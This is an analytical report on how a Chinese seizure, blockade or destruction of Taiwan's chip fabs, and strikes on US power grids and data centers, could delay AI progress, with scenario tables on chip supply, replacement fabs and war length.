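The last requirement is people who know how to run everything. Yadav and Reason suggest that the advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. Experienced engineers know how to find and correct small faults, and much of that knowledge isn't written in any manual. Some of these engineers would flee or refuse to work, and others would be dead or in the army.

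Captured fabs might still make some chips. Stocks of parts and materials could last for weeks or months, and an embargo would work only if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all maintained it. Yadav and Reason doubt that governments could keep up sanctions that also hurt their own economies. But stopping sales by a few specialized suppliers is much easier than enforcing a general break in trade with China, and the three governments already restrict what those suppliers may sell to China.

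### What China could gain anyway

China would prefer to capture the fabs in working order. In August 2026, 湖畔看局, a social media account that comments on Taiwan from Beijing, set out a plan for TSMC after unification, promising that the company would keep control of its business, gain closer access to the Chinese market and share its growth with smaller Taiwanese firms. The plan relies on TSMC's existing strengths, including its service to customers around the world, so it would work only if foreign governments accepted the conquest or at least kept trading.

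If China seized the factories, its quickest gain would be the chips already inside. TSMC normally has about ten weeks' worth of accelerators waiting for packaging and testing. At the average production rate for the year to mid-2026, these would equal about 3.7 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's rough estimate of all the AI computing power China had installed. China could use the finished chips immediately, but the rest would still need memory, most of it Korean, and working packaging lines.

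TSMC's staff would be a slower but perhaps larger gain for China. Taiwan's defense minister said in 2022 that its war games included no evacuation of TSMC's engineers, so most of them would probably still be on the island with their families and might have little choice about working. Even a few experienced people can help a competitor a great deal. Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, later helped Samsung and then SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, develop more advanced processes.

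China could also use the machines. In 2023, despite years of export controls, Huawei released a smartphone with an advanced chip that SMIC had made with older ASML equipment and tools from two American suppliers. More such equipment would let SMIC expand. The Dutch government bars ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so even broken ones would be valuable to Chinese engineers trying to build their own.

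Yadav and Reason take seriously the possibility that control of TSMC would end Chinese AI companies' shortage of computing power and let them overtake American companies. They acknowledge that this would require willing staff and a continuing supply of foreign inputs. Even if the captured fabs made only a tenth as many accelerators as before, China would gain the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s a year.

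China seems more likely to get some finished chips and useful equipment and know-how in the first two years, but little new leading-edge production. American companies would lose their supply in either case. Moulton similarly said that a Chinese seizure of TSMC could hurt the American economy as much as the company's destruction.

### Replacing the lithography machines

TSMC needed days to get its machines working again after the earthquakes, but replacing them would take years, because only ASML makes EUV machines and it makes them slowly. It shipped just over 200 in the eight years to May 2024, TechCentral reported, and in recent years it has sold roughly 40 to 55 a year, so the world had about 320 by late 2026. TSMC owned half of all ASML machines in 2022, according to Yadav and Reason, who probably mean EUV machines. If it still had that share, it would have about 160, most of them in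 Taiwan.

Replacing 160 ASML machines would take three to four years if every new one went to TSMC, and six to eight if TSMC received half. At over €200 million each, they would cost more than €32 billion. That is less than a tenth of what American companies were investing in AI in 2026, so ASML's output would limit replacement more than money would.

AI companies wouldn't have to wait for all of the machines to be replaced. In 2025, AI accelerators used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor dies. TSMC could probably make that many with around 20 EUV machines, which is about half a year of ASML's production. Even if AI's share has doubled since then, a year's production would be enough. Governments could also ask Samsung, Intel and the memory makers to give up some of their machines.

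A shortage of lithography machines would hold back phones and PCs for longer than AI, assuming AI companies could outbid everyone else. But a new EUV machine takes months to install and needs a finished clean room and hundreds of other machines around it, and a new fab takes years to build. AI accelerators would also need packaging, and AI companies already use almost all of TSMC's capacity for that. If the packaging plants were destroyed too, AI companies couldn't replace much of the lost capacity by outbidding phone makers.

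### Two years without Taiwanese chips

Two years is a cautious assumption for how long AI companies would go without Taiwanese accelerators. They might get some earlier if Taiwan stayed free and ASML could reactivate disabled machines there. Destroyed fabs would probably take longer to replace, and if China held working fabs, American companies might never get their supply back.

The table uses the same normal growth rates as for the blockade, fourfold a year for computing power and threefold for algorithms:

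| What happens during the two years | Delay |
|---|---|
| No new accelerators, but algorithms improve at their normal rate | 13 months |
| No new accelerators, and research slows because it needs them | 19 months |
| The same slowdown, but half of prewar deliveries return in the second year | 17 months |

The middle row is the best guess for a complete loss. It is the sum of the learning curve's delays for the first and second years, 8.7 and 10.2 months, or about 19 months in total. A leading company could save about two months by taking over computing power from other users. A third year without new chips would bring the delay to 30 months.

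In the last row, the deliveries that resume would come from factories in other countries. They shorten the delay by less than two months because half of the old supply is small compared with what the industry would otherwise have been making by then. In normal times, the company would have had 16 times as much computing power after two years.

A ceasefire would reopen the ports but wouldn't restore ruined machines or bring back engineers who had left. Suppose two wars each last three weeks. If the fabs survive and exports resume after six months, AI is delayed by five to eight months. If the fabs burn on the first day, the delay keeps growing long after the fighting ends and reaches 19 months.

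The delay would keep growing after the first replacement fabs opened. If chip deliveries returned after two years to their average level in the last year before the war, a leading company's computing power would grow by 75% in the third year instead of 300%, and AI would fall almost eight months further behind that year.

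## A war that lasts for years

Replacing destroyed fabs would take years, and the war could last as long. During the war, AI companies might get no chips even from undamaged fabs in Taiwan. Companies building fabs elsewhere would have to compete with the armed forces for workers and parts.

Experts disagree about when a war becomes a long one. In the late 1980s, RAND researchers called any war with the Soviet Union protracted if it lasted more than 30 days, according to the Modern War Institute. In *Protracted Great-Power War*, a CNAS study, Krepinevich (2020) sets the threshold at 18 months, when he expects a country's morale, industry and finances to come under considerable strain.

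### RAND's four cases

*War with China*, a 2016 RAND study for the US Army (Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola), varies the length and intensity of a war separately. Intensity depends on whether leaders on both sides let their forces carry out plans for all-out strikes at the start. Length depends on when one side loses the will to fight or decides that continuing would do it more harm than good.

| | Brief (days or weeks) | Long (about a year) |
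|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sporadic fighting, few losses, little economic damage | Few military losses, but growing economic ones, especially for China |
| Severe | Heavy military losses and a shock to China's trade | Very heavy losses, and much of the Western Pacific unsafe for merchant ships and planes |

RAND estimated GDP losses only for the long, severe war. After one year, China's GDP would be 25% to 35% lower and America's 5% to 10% lower. RAND assumed that shipowners would avoid the war zone even without a formal blockade. Trade between China and the United States would fall by 90%, China's trade with its region by 80% and its global trade by 50%. The United States would lose much less because most of its trade doesn't cross the Western Pacific.

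Bloomberg Economics later estimated an American loss of 6.6%, within RAND's range, but for different reasons. RAND counted lost trade, consumption and foreign investment income but didn't quantify the damage to East Asian supply chains, so its estimate leaves out most of the effect of missing chips. Bloomberg estimated an 11% loss for China, less than half of RAND's lowest figure.

RAND's economic data are also out of date. Exports to the United States fell from about 5% of China's GDP in 2013 to less than 3% in 2024. The study assumed that China wouldn't attack the American homeland except through cyberspace, because China had almost no conventional weapons that could reach that far. The analyst Iskander Rehman has since written that a long war would most likely threaten the homeland directly. China's nuclear arsenal has also grown, from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 600 in 2025.

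RAND's reasoning about how long a war would last has held up better. RAND expected China's missiles, aircraft and sensors to improve so much by 2025 that the two sides' losses would be closer to equal. Neither side could then tell early on that it was losing, so a severe war would be more likely to last a long time.

### Reasons to expect a long war

Neither the United States nor China could force the other to surrender. Krepinevich compares this kind of war to the Napoleonic Wars, when Britain controlled the sea and France the land, and neither could reach the other. The United States is very unlikely to invade China, and China can't land an army in America. Nuclear weapons also rule out the kind of total victory that ended the Second World War. Krepinevich therefore expects a negotiated settlement that leaves both governments in power and still competing.

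Both countries could also rebuild their forces. RAND expected a severe war to use up much of their military strength within months. After that, the war would become a contest between their industries, and RAND thought its outcome depended on too many factors to predict.

China's leaders might find defeat harder to accept than further losses. Greitens (2025), in *Pathways to Protraction*, writes that few experts on China's politics and military think Xi Jinping would give up after a failed landing. He has tied unification to his promise of national revival, so failure could threaten the regime. He might keep fighting, hoping to wear out Taiwan and the United States. A blockade would be the obvious next step, and Chinese military texts describe a joint blockade as a large, long operation.

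A settlement can become harder to reach as a war goes on. Greitens notes that officials may hide bad news from China's leaders, and that war aims tend to grow with the sacrifices people have made. Krepinevich finds that sacrifice had this effect in the First World War, when governments wanted a victory that would justify the deaths.

The War on the Rocks website points out that China and the United States both plan for a quick, decisive battle, and at least one of them will fail to win it. The Strategist's *The protraction trap* (2026) adds that alliances can make a war harder to end. Much of this literature comes from defense specialists who want governments to prepare for a long war, so it may give too little attention to the reasons a war might be short.

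### What could end the war sooner

The strongest reason to expect a shorter war is how much a long one would hurt China. The German Marshall Fund report warns that economic disruption, military losses and unrest could undermine Xi's authority. Chinese military writing mostly treats a long war as something to avoid, according to Greitens, although China has begun to prepare for sanctions and interrupted trade.

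But economic ruin doesn't reliably stop a war. RAND notes that Germany's GDP fell by 29% in the First World War and by 64% in the Second, when Japan's fell by 52%. Both countries fought on until they had little choice. China might give up sooner over Taiwan than Germany and Japan did when their own survival was at stake. A change of leader might not bring peace either. According to the Taipei Times, the German Marshall Fund report suggests that China's army could back a rival who promised to restore national pride.

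Nuclear weapons could shorten or lengthen the war. Fear of them might push both sides into a ceasefire. But if both sides felt sure that neither would use them, they might fight a conventional war longer. Greitens quotes the political scientist Joshua Rovner, who warns that efforts to avoid a nuclear catastrophe could make a long, grueling fight more likely. A long war also carries its own nuclear risk. CNAS (2024) expects small nuclear weapons to look more useful as conventional missiles run out.

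The case for a long war is convincing if neither side has won after the first few months. In a later article for the Hudson Institute, Krepinevich calls a protracted conventional war with China "perhaps likely". The fighting probably wouldn't stay as intense as in the first week, because neither side has enough weapons to sustain that for years. A blockade with occasional missile strikes seems more plausible, and it could still keep chips from leaving Taiwan.

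### Ukraine and the length of wars

Early forecasts of the war in Ukraine show how wrong such judgments can be. In early February 2022, General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a Russian invasion. Two days after the invasion began, Russia's state news agency published an article celebrating victory, then deleted it. The war was still going on at the end of 2025, more than 1,400 days after it began.

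Forecasters also overestimated the damage to Russia's economy. In April 2022 the World Bank predicted that it would shrink by about 11% that year, but according to Russia's official statistics it shrank by only 1% to 2%. But Russia could keep selling oil and trading across its land borders, while China would depend more on sea routes that the war had made dangerous.

Such errors are common. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Great Power War* found that politicians and military planners held poor assumptions in all ten of the great-power wars it examined since 1815. The 2016 study lists eight strategic blunders in which leaders underestimated how long a war would last, from Napoleon's invasion of Russia to the American invasion of Iraq. But a list of blunders leaves out the wars that ended when leaders expected them to.

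Wars can also end sooner than forecast. In August 2021, American officials thought Kabul might hold out against the Taliban for another 30 to 90 days, but it fell within the week. Ukraine is therefore better evidence that forecasts are unreliable than that a war over Taiwan would be long. Someone who expects the war to last three months should take seriously the possibility that it lasts three weeks or three years.

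### Five years of war

Suppose a war stops Taiwan's chip exports for five years, and factories elsewhere begin to deliver accelerators in the third year. That timing is a guess. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world processor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

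The table uses the same normal growth rates and learning curve as before and measures deliveries in computing power. It assumes that each accelerator lasts six years, the top of Epoch AI's range, because companies would have strong reasons to keep old machines running.

| Year of the war | Prewar chips still working at year's end | Deliveries, compared with the last year of peace | Computing power at year's end (start = 1) | Total delay |
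|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | None | 1.0 | 9 months |
| Second | 98% | None | 1.0 | 19 months |
| Third | 94% | Half | 1.3 | 28 months |
| Fourth | 85% | The same | 2.0 | 37 months |
| Fifth | 62% | Double | 3.2 | 45 months |

In the first year, AI companies rely on the chips they already have and those still being installed. Better algorithms alone bring a little over a quarter of the usual progress. This is the most certain part of the forecast because it depends mainly on machines that already exist.

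In the second year, progress falls to about 14% of normal, because another year of experiments on the same machines adds less than the first did. Almost all the chips still work, so the slowdown comes from a lack of growth in computing power.

Chip breakdowns would matter more later in the war, because most of the stock would be new when it starts. If the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year, 62% of the chips would be less than a year old. Without new deliveries, breakdowns would outweigh the gains from better algorithms only in the fifth year, or in the second if chips lasted just three years. Chips probably last closer to six years, though a wartime shortage of spare parts could shorten that.

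New factories could fairly easily keep computing power from shrinking. To replace broken chips, they would have to deliver about 5% as much computing power in the third year as the industry did in the last year of peace, 12% in the fourth and 31% in the fifth. Returning to the old growth rate would be much harder, because deliveries would have to be more than five times their prewar level for computing power to quadruple in the fourth year. The delay therefore keeps growing even after chip production has fully recovered.

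### What governments could change

In a war that lasted years, the American government would probably direct part of the chip industry. It could give accelerators priority over phone chips and pay for packaging lines that no company would build on its own. Money needn't be the limit, since the United States spent more than a third of its GDP on the military at the height of the Second World War, and AI investment was 1.8% of GDP in 2026. But more chips wouldn't necessarily speed up frontier AI, because the armed forces might claim some of the computing power.

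A lack of electricity is unlikely to slow AI progress in the first two years if the grid is undamaged, because data centers would already have power for the chips that never arrived. Shortages could become a problem once chip deliveries recovered, especially if builders had stopped work on power plants or couldn't replace Chinese electrical equipment.

A long war would also give China time to catch up. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a war would disrupt Chinese chip production less than Taiwan's. At Huawei's 2025 share of the market, China would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year. If it made that many in the first year and doubled production each year after, its computing power would grow from about an eighth of America's to half by the end of the fifth year, even if America recovered as shown in the table. China might not manage this, since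 it would need far more high-bandwidth memory and its factories might come under attack.

### How sure the five-year estimate is

After five years of war, AI would be where it would otherwise have been after 15 months. This assumes that a leading company's computing power would quadruple every year in peacetime. That growth couldn't continue for five years, because it would amount to a thousandfold increase. This doesn't affect the result much, since the comparison uses only the first 15 months of peacetime growth.

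The speed of research matters more. If algorithms kept improving at their normal rate throughout, the delay would be 28 months instead of 45. If no new factories opened, the delay would be 55 months. The lifetime of the chips makes little difference in the end. If chips lasted three years, the delay after the third year would be 35 months instead of 28, but after the fifth year it would be only about three months longer, because most of the working chips would be new by then.

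Taiwan's exports might also resume while the war continued. Russia's navy closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports in February 2022, but grain ships began leaving again that August under an agreement with Russia. After Russia withdrew in 2023, Ukraine opened its own shipping route. China would have more reason to stop accelerators than Russia had to stop grain, and the fabs would need a steady supply of fuel. But if trade resumed after a year and the fabs survived, AI progress would be delayed by about 10 to 13 months, even if the fighting went on for several more years.

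## New chip factories and subsidies after a supply shock

The estimate for a five-year war assumes that factories outside Taiwan begin to deliver accelerators in the third year. Several such factories were running or under construction by late 2026. Losing Taiwan's chip supply might also push governments and companies to build far more of them than they would have in peacetime, which could speed up AI progress after a few slow years. That would require the new factories to more than replace the capacity lost in the war.

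### Factories outside Taiwan at the end of 2026

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, matters most for AI. Its first fab already makes 4 nm chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell processors, according to The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State*. TSMC originally planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month there, according to Machine Design's *A Bargaining Chip*. Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported that TSMC's total 3 nm capacity was close to 150,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026, when the Arizona site was not yet producing 3 nm chips.

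The later Arizona fabs will use newer processes. TSMC has finished building the second and expects high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027, Observer reported. It plans to start moving machines into the third in September 2027 and has begun preparing the site of the fourth (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Construction of a fifth phase starts on December 4, 2026.

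TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, enough for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. Even when all of these are finished, only about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below will be in the United States, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that he had a plan but no firm schedule for completing the sites (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

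Samsung is spending $37 billion in Texas but has delayed opening its new fab there, according to The Economist's *Why Trump’s MAGA AI ambitions will be still tied to Taiwan*. Intel began mass production with 18A, its most advanced process, in Arizona in the fall of 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Intel uses 18A mainly for its own processors.

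Packaging, which still happens mostly in Taiwan even for Arizona's chips, is further behind. TSMC aims to offer CoWoS in Arizona by 2029, while the American packaging company Amkor plans to start production nearby in early 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. Wei told investors that he welcomed EMIB, Intel's own method of joining chips, because it could reduce the load on TSMC's packaging lines.

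| Plant | Technology | State in late 2026 | Planned production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Receiving machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and below | Under construction | 2028 or later |
| Intel Arizona | 18A | Running | Since 2025 |
| Samsung Texas | 2 nm | Not yet open | 2027 |
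| Amkor Arizona | Packaging | Under construction | Early 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging | CoWoS | Under construction | By 2029 |
| Terafab, Texas (Elon Musk's companies) | Undecided | Planned | Second half of 2028, by Musk's uncertain estimate |

### How much they could supply during a cutoff

The first Arizona fab could supply about 40% of the processor dies that AI companies need, provided that Apple and other customers gave up their share of its output. This assumes that the fab makes 20,000 wafers a month, that each yields 60 good dies, and that one packaging wafer holds 15 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, with two dies each. TSMC's 100,000 or so packaging wafers a month would then require about 50,000 processor wafers.

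But few of those dies could become accelerators in the first year. South Korea, Malaysia and the United States have some packaging lines, mostly owned by Amkor, Samsung and Intel, but they are small next to TSMC's. Companies would also have to adapt accelerators designed for CoWoS before using most of these lines.

The table shows rough guesses for a cutoff that begins in early 2027, assuming South Korea stays out of the war and keeps shipping memory. The last column is also based on the assumption that packaging capacity would otherwise have kept growing by 43% a year, as it did in 2026.

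| Year of the cutoff | Accelerators, compared with late 2026 | Accelerators, compared with normal for that year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5% | Under 4% |
| Second | 10–20% | 5–10% |
| Fourth | 50–150% | 12–36% |

The second-year deliveries would come mainly from Amkor and Intel. Two years without Taiwanese chips would cause a 19-month delay, and these deliveries would shorten it by only about half a month. By the fourth year, TSMC could be packaging chips in Arizona, using dies from three or more fabs. Replacing the whole prewar supply by then seems possible, because TSMC added about 60,000 wafers a month of packaging capacity in Taiwan between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026. But it had experienced staff and nearby suppliers there, which is why the range is so wide.

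The starting date matters a great deal. If the cutoff began in 2030, much of this capacity would already be running.

### From the chip shortage to a working fab

The 2020–22 shortage is the most recent example of how governments respond when chips are scarce. Carmakers suffered most, and the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that they would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles and lose $210 billion in revenue in 2021.

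Congress responded with the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. It set aside about $52 billion, including $39 billion for factories, and added a tax credit for 25% of a chip plant's cost. The government finalized TSMC's $6.6 billion grant in November 2024, 27 months after Biden signed the law.

By then TSMC's first Arizona fab was almost ready. According to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*, TSMC announced the fab in May 2020 and started building it in April 2021, well before the law. TSMC announced in December 2022 that it had started building the second fab, so high-volume production there will begin about five years after the law.

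Samsung had planned to open its Texas fab in 2024 but struggled to find customers. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Samsung, and La Nouvelle Tribune now gives an opening date of 2027. Weak demand for expensive American chips therefore caused some of the delays of the past few years. If Taiwan's chips were cut off, buyers would take whatever a working fab could make.

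The shortage didn't cause an AI boom by adding chipmaking capacity. World chip sales fell by about 8% in 2023, while AI companies still couldn't get enough accelerators. The earlier shortage had mainly affected cheap chips for cars and appliances, whereas accelerators were held up by a lack of advanced packaging and memory. Huge orders from AI companies led TSMC to expand in Taiwan, which met much of the new demand. Investment after a war could also go to the wrong part of the industry for AI, especially if carmakers again complained the loudest.

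### Synthetic rubber in the Second World War

The United States has replaced a lost material much faster than this. It lost access to about 90% of its natural rubber in early 1942, when Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. Americans had used about 775,000 tons in 1941, when their factories made only 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber.

| Year | American synthetic rubber output | Share of 1941 rubber consumption |
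|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 22,000 tons | 3% |
| 1943 | 230,000 tons | 30% |
| 1944 | 760,000 tons | 98% |

The government paid roughly $700 million for about 50 plants and hired private companies to run them. The large rubber companies shared their patents and agreed on a common recipe. When oil-based ingredients were slow to arrive, the program used grain alcohol, which cost more. Builders had guaranteed buyers, so they didn't have to worry that cheap natural rubber would ruin them after the war.

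The estimates for chips reasonably assume a somewhat slower recovery than rubber's. German and American chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and the plants resembled others that American engineers had built. The government rationed gasoline partly so that people would drive less and their tires would last longer. The United States also had more than 500,000 tons of rubber in storage, while AI companies have no comparable store of new accelerators.

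Still, the rubber program suggests that an emergency effort could take less than the CHIPS Act's five years. A government that ordered plants without waiting for grant negotiations, and promised to buy everything they made, could probably save a year or two.

### What emergency rules can't speed up

Permits would be the easiest obstacle to remove, because a wartime government could waive many of the requirements within days. In 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed overregulation and local inspectors for slowing TSMC in Arizona, TrendForce reported. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its fourth fab and a packaging plant, according to ANI's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*.

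Workers are harder to find. In 2023 TSMC postponed the opening of its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked people who could install the machines, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The site now employs 12,000 to 15,000 construction workers. The government expects the project to need another 40,000 construction and trade workers over the next four years, according to Republic World. A war economy would need many of the same electricians and welders for shipyards and weapons factories.

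TSMC's engineers may be the scarcest resource. In 2024 about half of the company's 2,200 employees in Arizona came from Taiwan. They would presumably stay in Arizona during a war, but they depend on colleagues at home for new processes and for help with unusual faults. If those colleagues couldn't leave Taiwan or communicate freely, the Arizona staff could probably keep making their existing chips but would struggle to develop better ones.

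TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume. Copying an existing process is much faster. TSMC expects its second Arizona fab to reach high-volume production within a year of receiving its first machines. Constructing the building for a new fab would add two years or more, so factories already under construction would provide most of the chips in the first three years.

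Customers who switched to Samsung or Intel would also need time to rework their designs, make new masks (the stencils for printing circuits) and fix early faults. TSMC's Wei said choosing a chipmaker is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", though he has an interest in making customers think switching is hard. Nvidia had Samsung make its gaming chips in 2020, which shows that customers can switch with enough notice.

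Chipmaking machines would probably limit AI less than staff or packaging would, because making AI accelerators takes only about as many EUV machines as ASML builds in half a year. A shortage of Chinese minerals or Japanese photoresist could still leave a finished fab idle.

### Tariffs and subsidies

Biden mainly paid companies to build in the United States, while Trump mainly threatened them with tariffs. The history of TSMC's Arizona plan doesn't clearly favor either approach:

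| Date | Total planned investment | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | Before the CHIPS Act |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Four months after the CHIPS Act |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Preliminary agreement on a grant |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Tariff threats |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Tariffs and tax credits |

Trump credits his tariffs, but construction began under Biden with some support from the CHIPS Act (Boak, 2026, *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion*). Wei gives a third reason, strong demand from American customers. He said this demand led TSMC to bring production at the second fab forward from 2028 to 2027, and he explained the latest $100 billion in the same way. Wei has reason to avoid offending either party, but the timing supports his explanation, because the largest increases came during the AI boom.

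Subsidies address the higher cost of making chips in the United States. Industry executives put the difference at over 25%, according to Newsmax. Many chip buyers have seen little reason to pay it, because a halt in Taiwan's exports would hurt their competitors just as much. In 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for chip plants to 35%, but only for plants that start construction by the end of 2026. The Daily Upside reports that TSMC's possible Texas site probably depends on an extension.

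A tariff can make Taiwanese chips as expensive as American ones, but it raises prices for AI companies. This may be why Trump exempted chips for American data centers when he imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips in January 2026. Even so, according to 聯合新聞網, TSMC wants to package chips in Arizona partly to avoid a tariff of at least 15% on chips returning from Taiwan.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants to move 40% of Taiwan's chipmaking to the United States. TSMC's whole $265 billion plan would put a smaller share than that of its newest-process production there. In peacetime, with Taiwanese chips cheap, reaching 40% would probably take both tariffs and subsidies.

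After a cutoff, tariffs would be useless because there would be no Taiwanese chips to tax. Companies building chip factories would worry that the war might end soon and leave them with an expensive factory and no customers. Guaranteed purchases would do the most to ease that worry, as they did for rubber.

### When a delay could become a lead

The best argument that a shock could eventually speed AI up is that chipmakers are too cautious in peacetime. The technology newsletter Stratechery argues that TSMC's reluctance to invest has already cost the biggest technology companies revenue, because they couldn't get enough chips. A government frightened by a shock would worry less about building too much capacity.

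But TSMC was already becoming less cautious without a war. Its capital spending rose by 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Much of the investment that might follow a war would therefore have happened anyway. A war would also stop work on the 13 plants TSMC is building in Taiwan, so new factories elsewhere would have to replace both Taiwan's existing capacity and the capacity it was about to add.

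Even a return to the old growth rate would leave the delay as it was, so AI companies would need faster growth than before to catch up. The table assumes a normal growth in computing power of fourfold a year and algorithms that improve at their usual rate once the conflict is over:

| Growth in computing power after the conflict | Progress regained each year | Time to make up 5 months | Time to make up 19 months |
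|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 1.1 months | 4.6 years | 18 years |
| 6-fold a year | 2.0 months | 2.6 years | 9.7 years |
| 8-fold a year | 3.3 months | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |

If algorithmic progress sped up in proportion to the growth in computing power, these times would be a little over half as long. Even then, making up 19 months at eightfold growth would require computing power to increase by a factor of several hundred. If algorithmic progress didn't speed up, the factor would be more than 100,000. A lead after two years without Taiwanese chips is therefore very unlikely.

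AI companies could more easily catch up to where they would have been without a war if a limit such as electricity supply would have slowed their growth anyway. They would then reach the same limit a few years late. They would get ahead only if the war raised that limit, perhaps by making governments build power plants that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

A lead is most plausible if Taiwan's fabs survive and soon export again, because the new factories would then add to their output. American production of synthetic rubber fell by about half between 1945 and 1949, once natural rubber was available again after World War II, but new chip factories might keep their customers, since Wei expects very strong demand until 2029 or 2030. A lead would also require governments to favor accelerators over other chips and investors to keep paying for data centers.

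A short quarantine comes closest to meeting these conditions because it would delay AI so little. If new fabs built afterwards raised growth from fourfold to 4.2-fold a year, AI would gain about a week each year and make up the whole delay from a four-week quarantine in a little more than two years. But new fabs take at least three years to build, so AI would only move ahead of where it would have been without the quarantine five or six years later, and the lead would be a few weeks at most in its first years.

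## Attacks on American power grids and data centers

In the conflicts discussed so far, AI companies lose future deliveries of accelerators. An attack on the United States, which has most of the world's installed accelerators, could also disable ones already in use by cutting off their electricity or damaging their data centers. Disabling half the world's accelerators would immediately set its AI computing power back by almost nine months, since the stock normally takes about that long to double.

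But the loss could end within hours if the attack only cut off electricity. The delay to AI progress therefore depends mainly on whether the attack damages anything that takes a long time to replace.

### Volt Typhoon

Most of the public evidence concerns a Chinese hacking group called Volt Typhoon. Microsoft and American intelligence agencies first drew attention to it in 2023, according to The Cipher Brief. In February 2024, American agencies confirmed that the group had broken into the computer networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies. It had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

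Chinese hackers usually want information, but officials think Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt vital infrastructure. Joyce (2024), a former cybersecurity chief at the National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress this, and Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral, testified that the hackers intended to lie dormant until Beijing decided to strike. The Chinese government denies any involvement, but the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans there took this as a warning about Taiwan.

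Experts disagree about how much access Volt Typhoon still has. Kristina Walter of the NSA said in 2025 that the group's campaign had failed to persist in critical infrastructure (HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*). The security company Dragos reported in 2026 that the group had kept attacking American utilities through 2025 and was still active. Dragos thinks some of the breaches may never be discovered (The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*). Dragos sells protection to utilities, and the NSA has its own reasons to claim success. Both could be partly right, because hackers removed from the networks where they were found may remain in others. In April 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners again named Volt Typhoon in a warning about Chinese threats to critical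 infrastructure (Bloomberg's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026)).

Utility Dive reported that nobody has traced an American blackout to a cyberattack. The public findings show that China wanted the ability to cause one, but not how large it could be or how long it would last.

### Missiles that can reach the mainland

RAND's 2016 assumption that China would attack the American homeland only through cyberspace is out of date. The Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), calls the homeland "increasingly vulnerable" to China's growing arsenal. One of its charts lists the DF-27, a conventional ballistic missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km, as already fielded. *China’s DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025) points out that this range covers Alaska,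 Hawaii and parts of the mainland, and that no other country is publicly known to have an operational conventional missile of intercontinental range.

The Pentagon's report mentions the DF-27 only in that chart, whereas the previous year's report discussed it in several passages (California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*). If the chart is right, the missile couldn't reach the three largest AI data centers, which are in the Midwest and the South, more than 9,000 km from China. One version of the missile is designed to hit ships, which would probably be more urgent targets in a war over Taiwan.

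Chinese bombers could also launch missiles at the United States, according to Jones's testimony to the House intelligence committee, *25 Years After 9/11*. He cites Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases as a sign that drones can strike deep inside an enemy's territory. China couldn't easily keep up a bombing campaign across the Pacific, so a few strikes on the US mainland are more plausible than the thousands that Ukraine has suffered.

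### How much computing power one site holds

The largest AI data center in November 2026 was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs accelerators for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity at about 1,037 megawatts. San Diego uses 800 megawatts on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. These estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at one site in Wisconsin in 2028.

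Even the largest site held only roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. The computing power of whichever site is largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, slightly faster than the world total has grown. About 30 sites held around a quarter of the world's AI computing power in March 2026, according to the method note in *Largest AI Data Center*. An attacker would have to disable dozens of sites to undo a year of the industry's growth.

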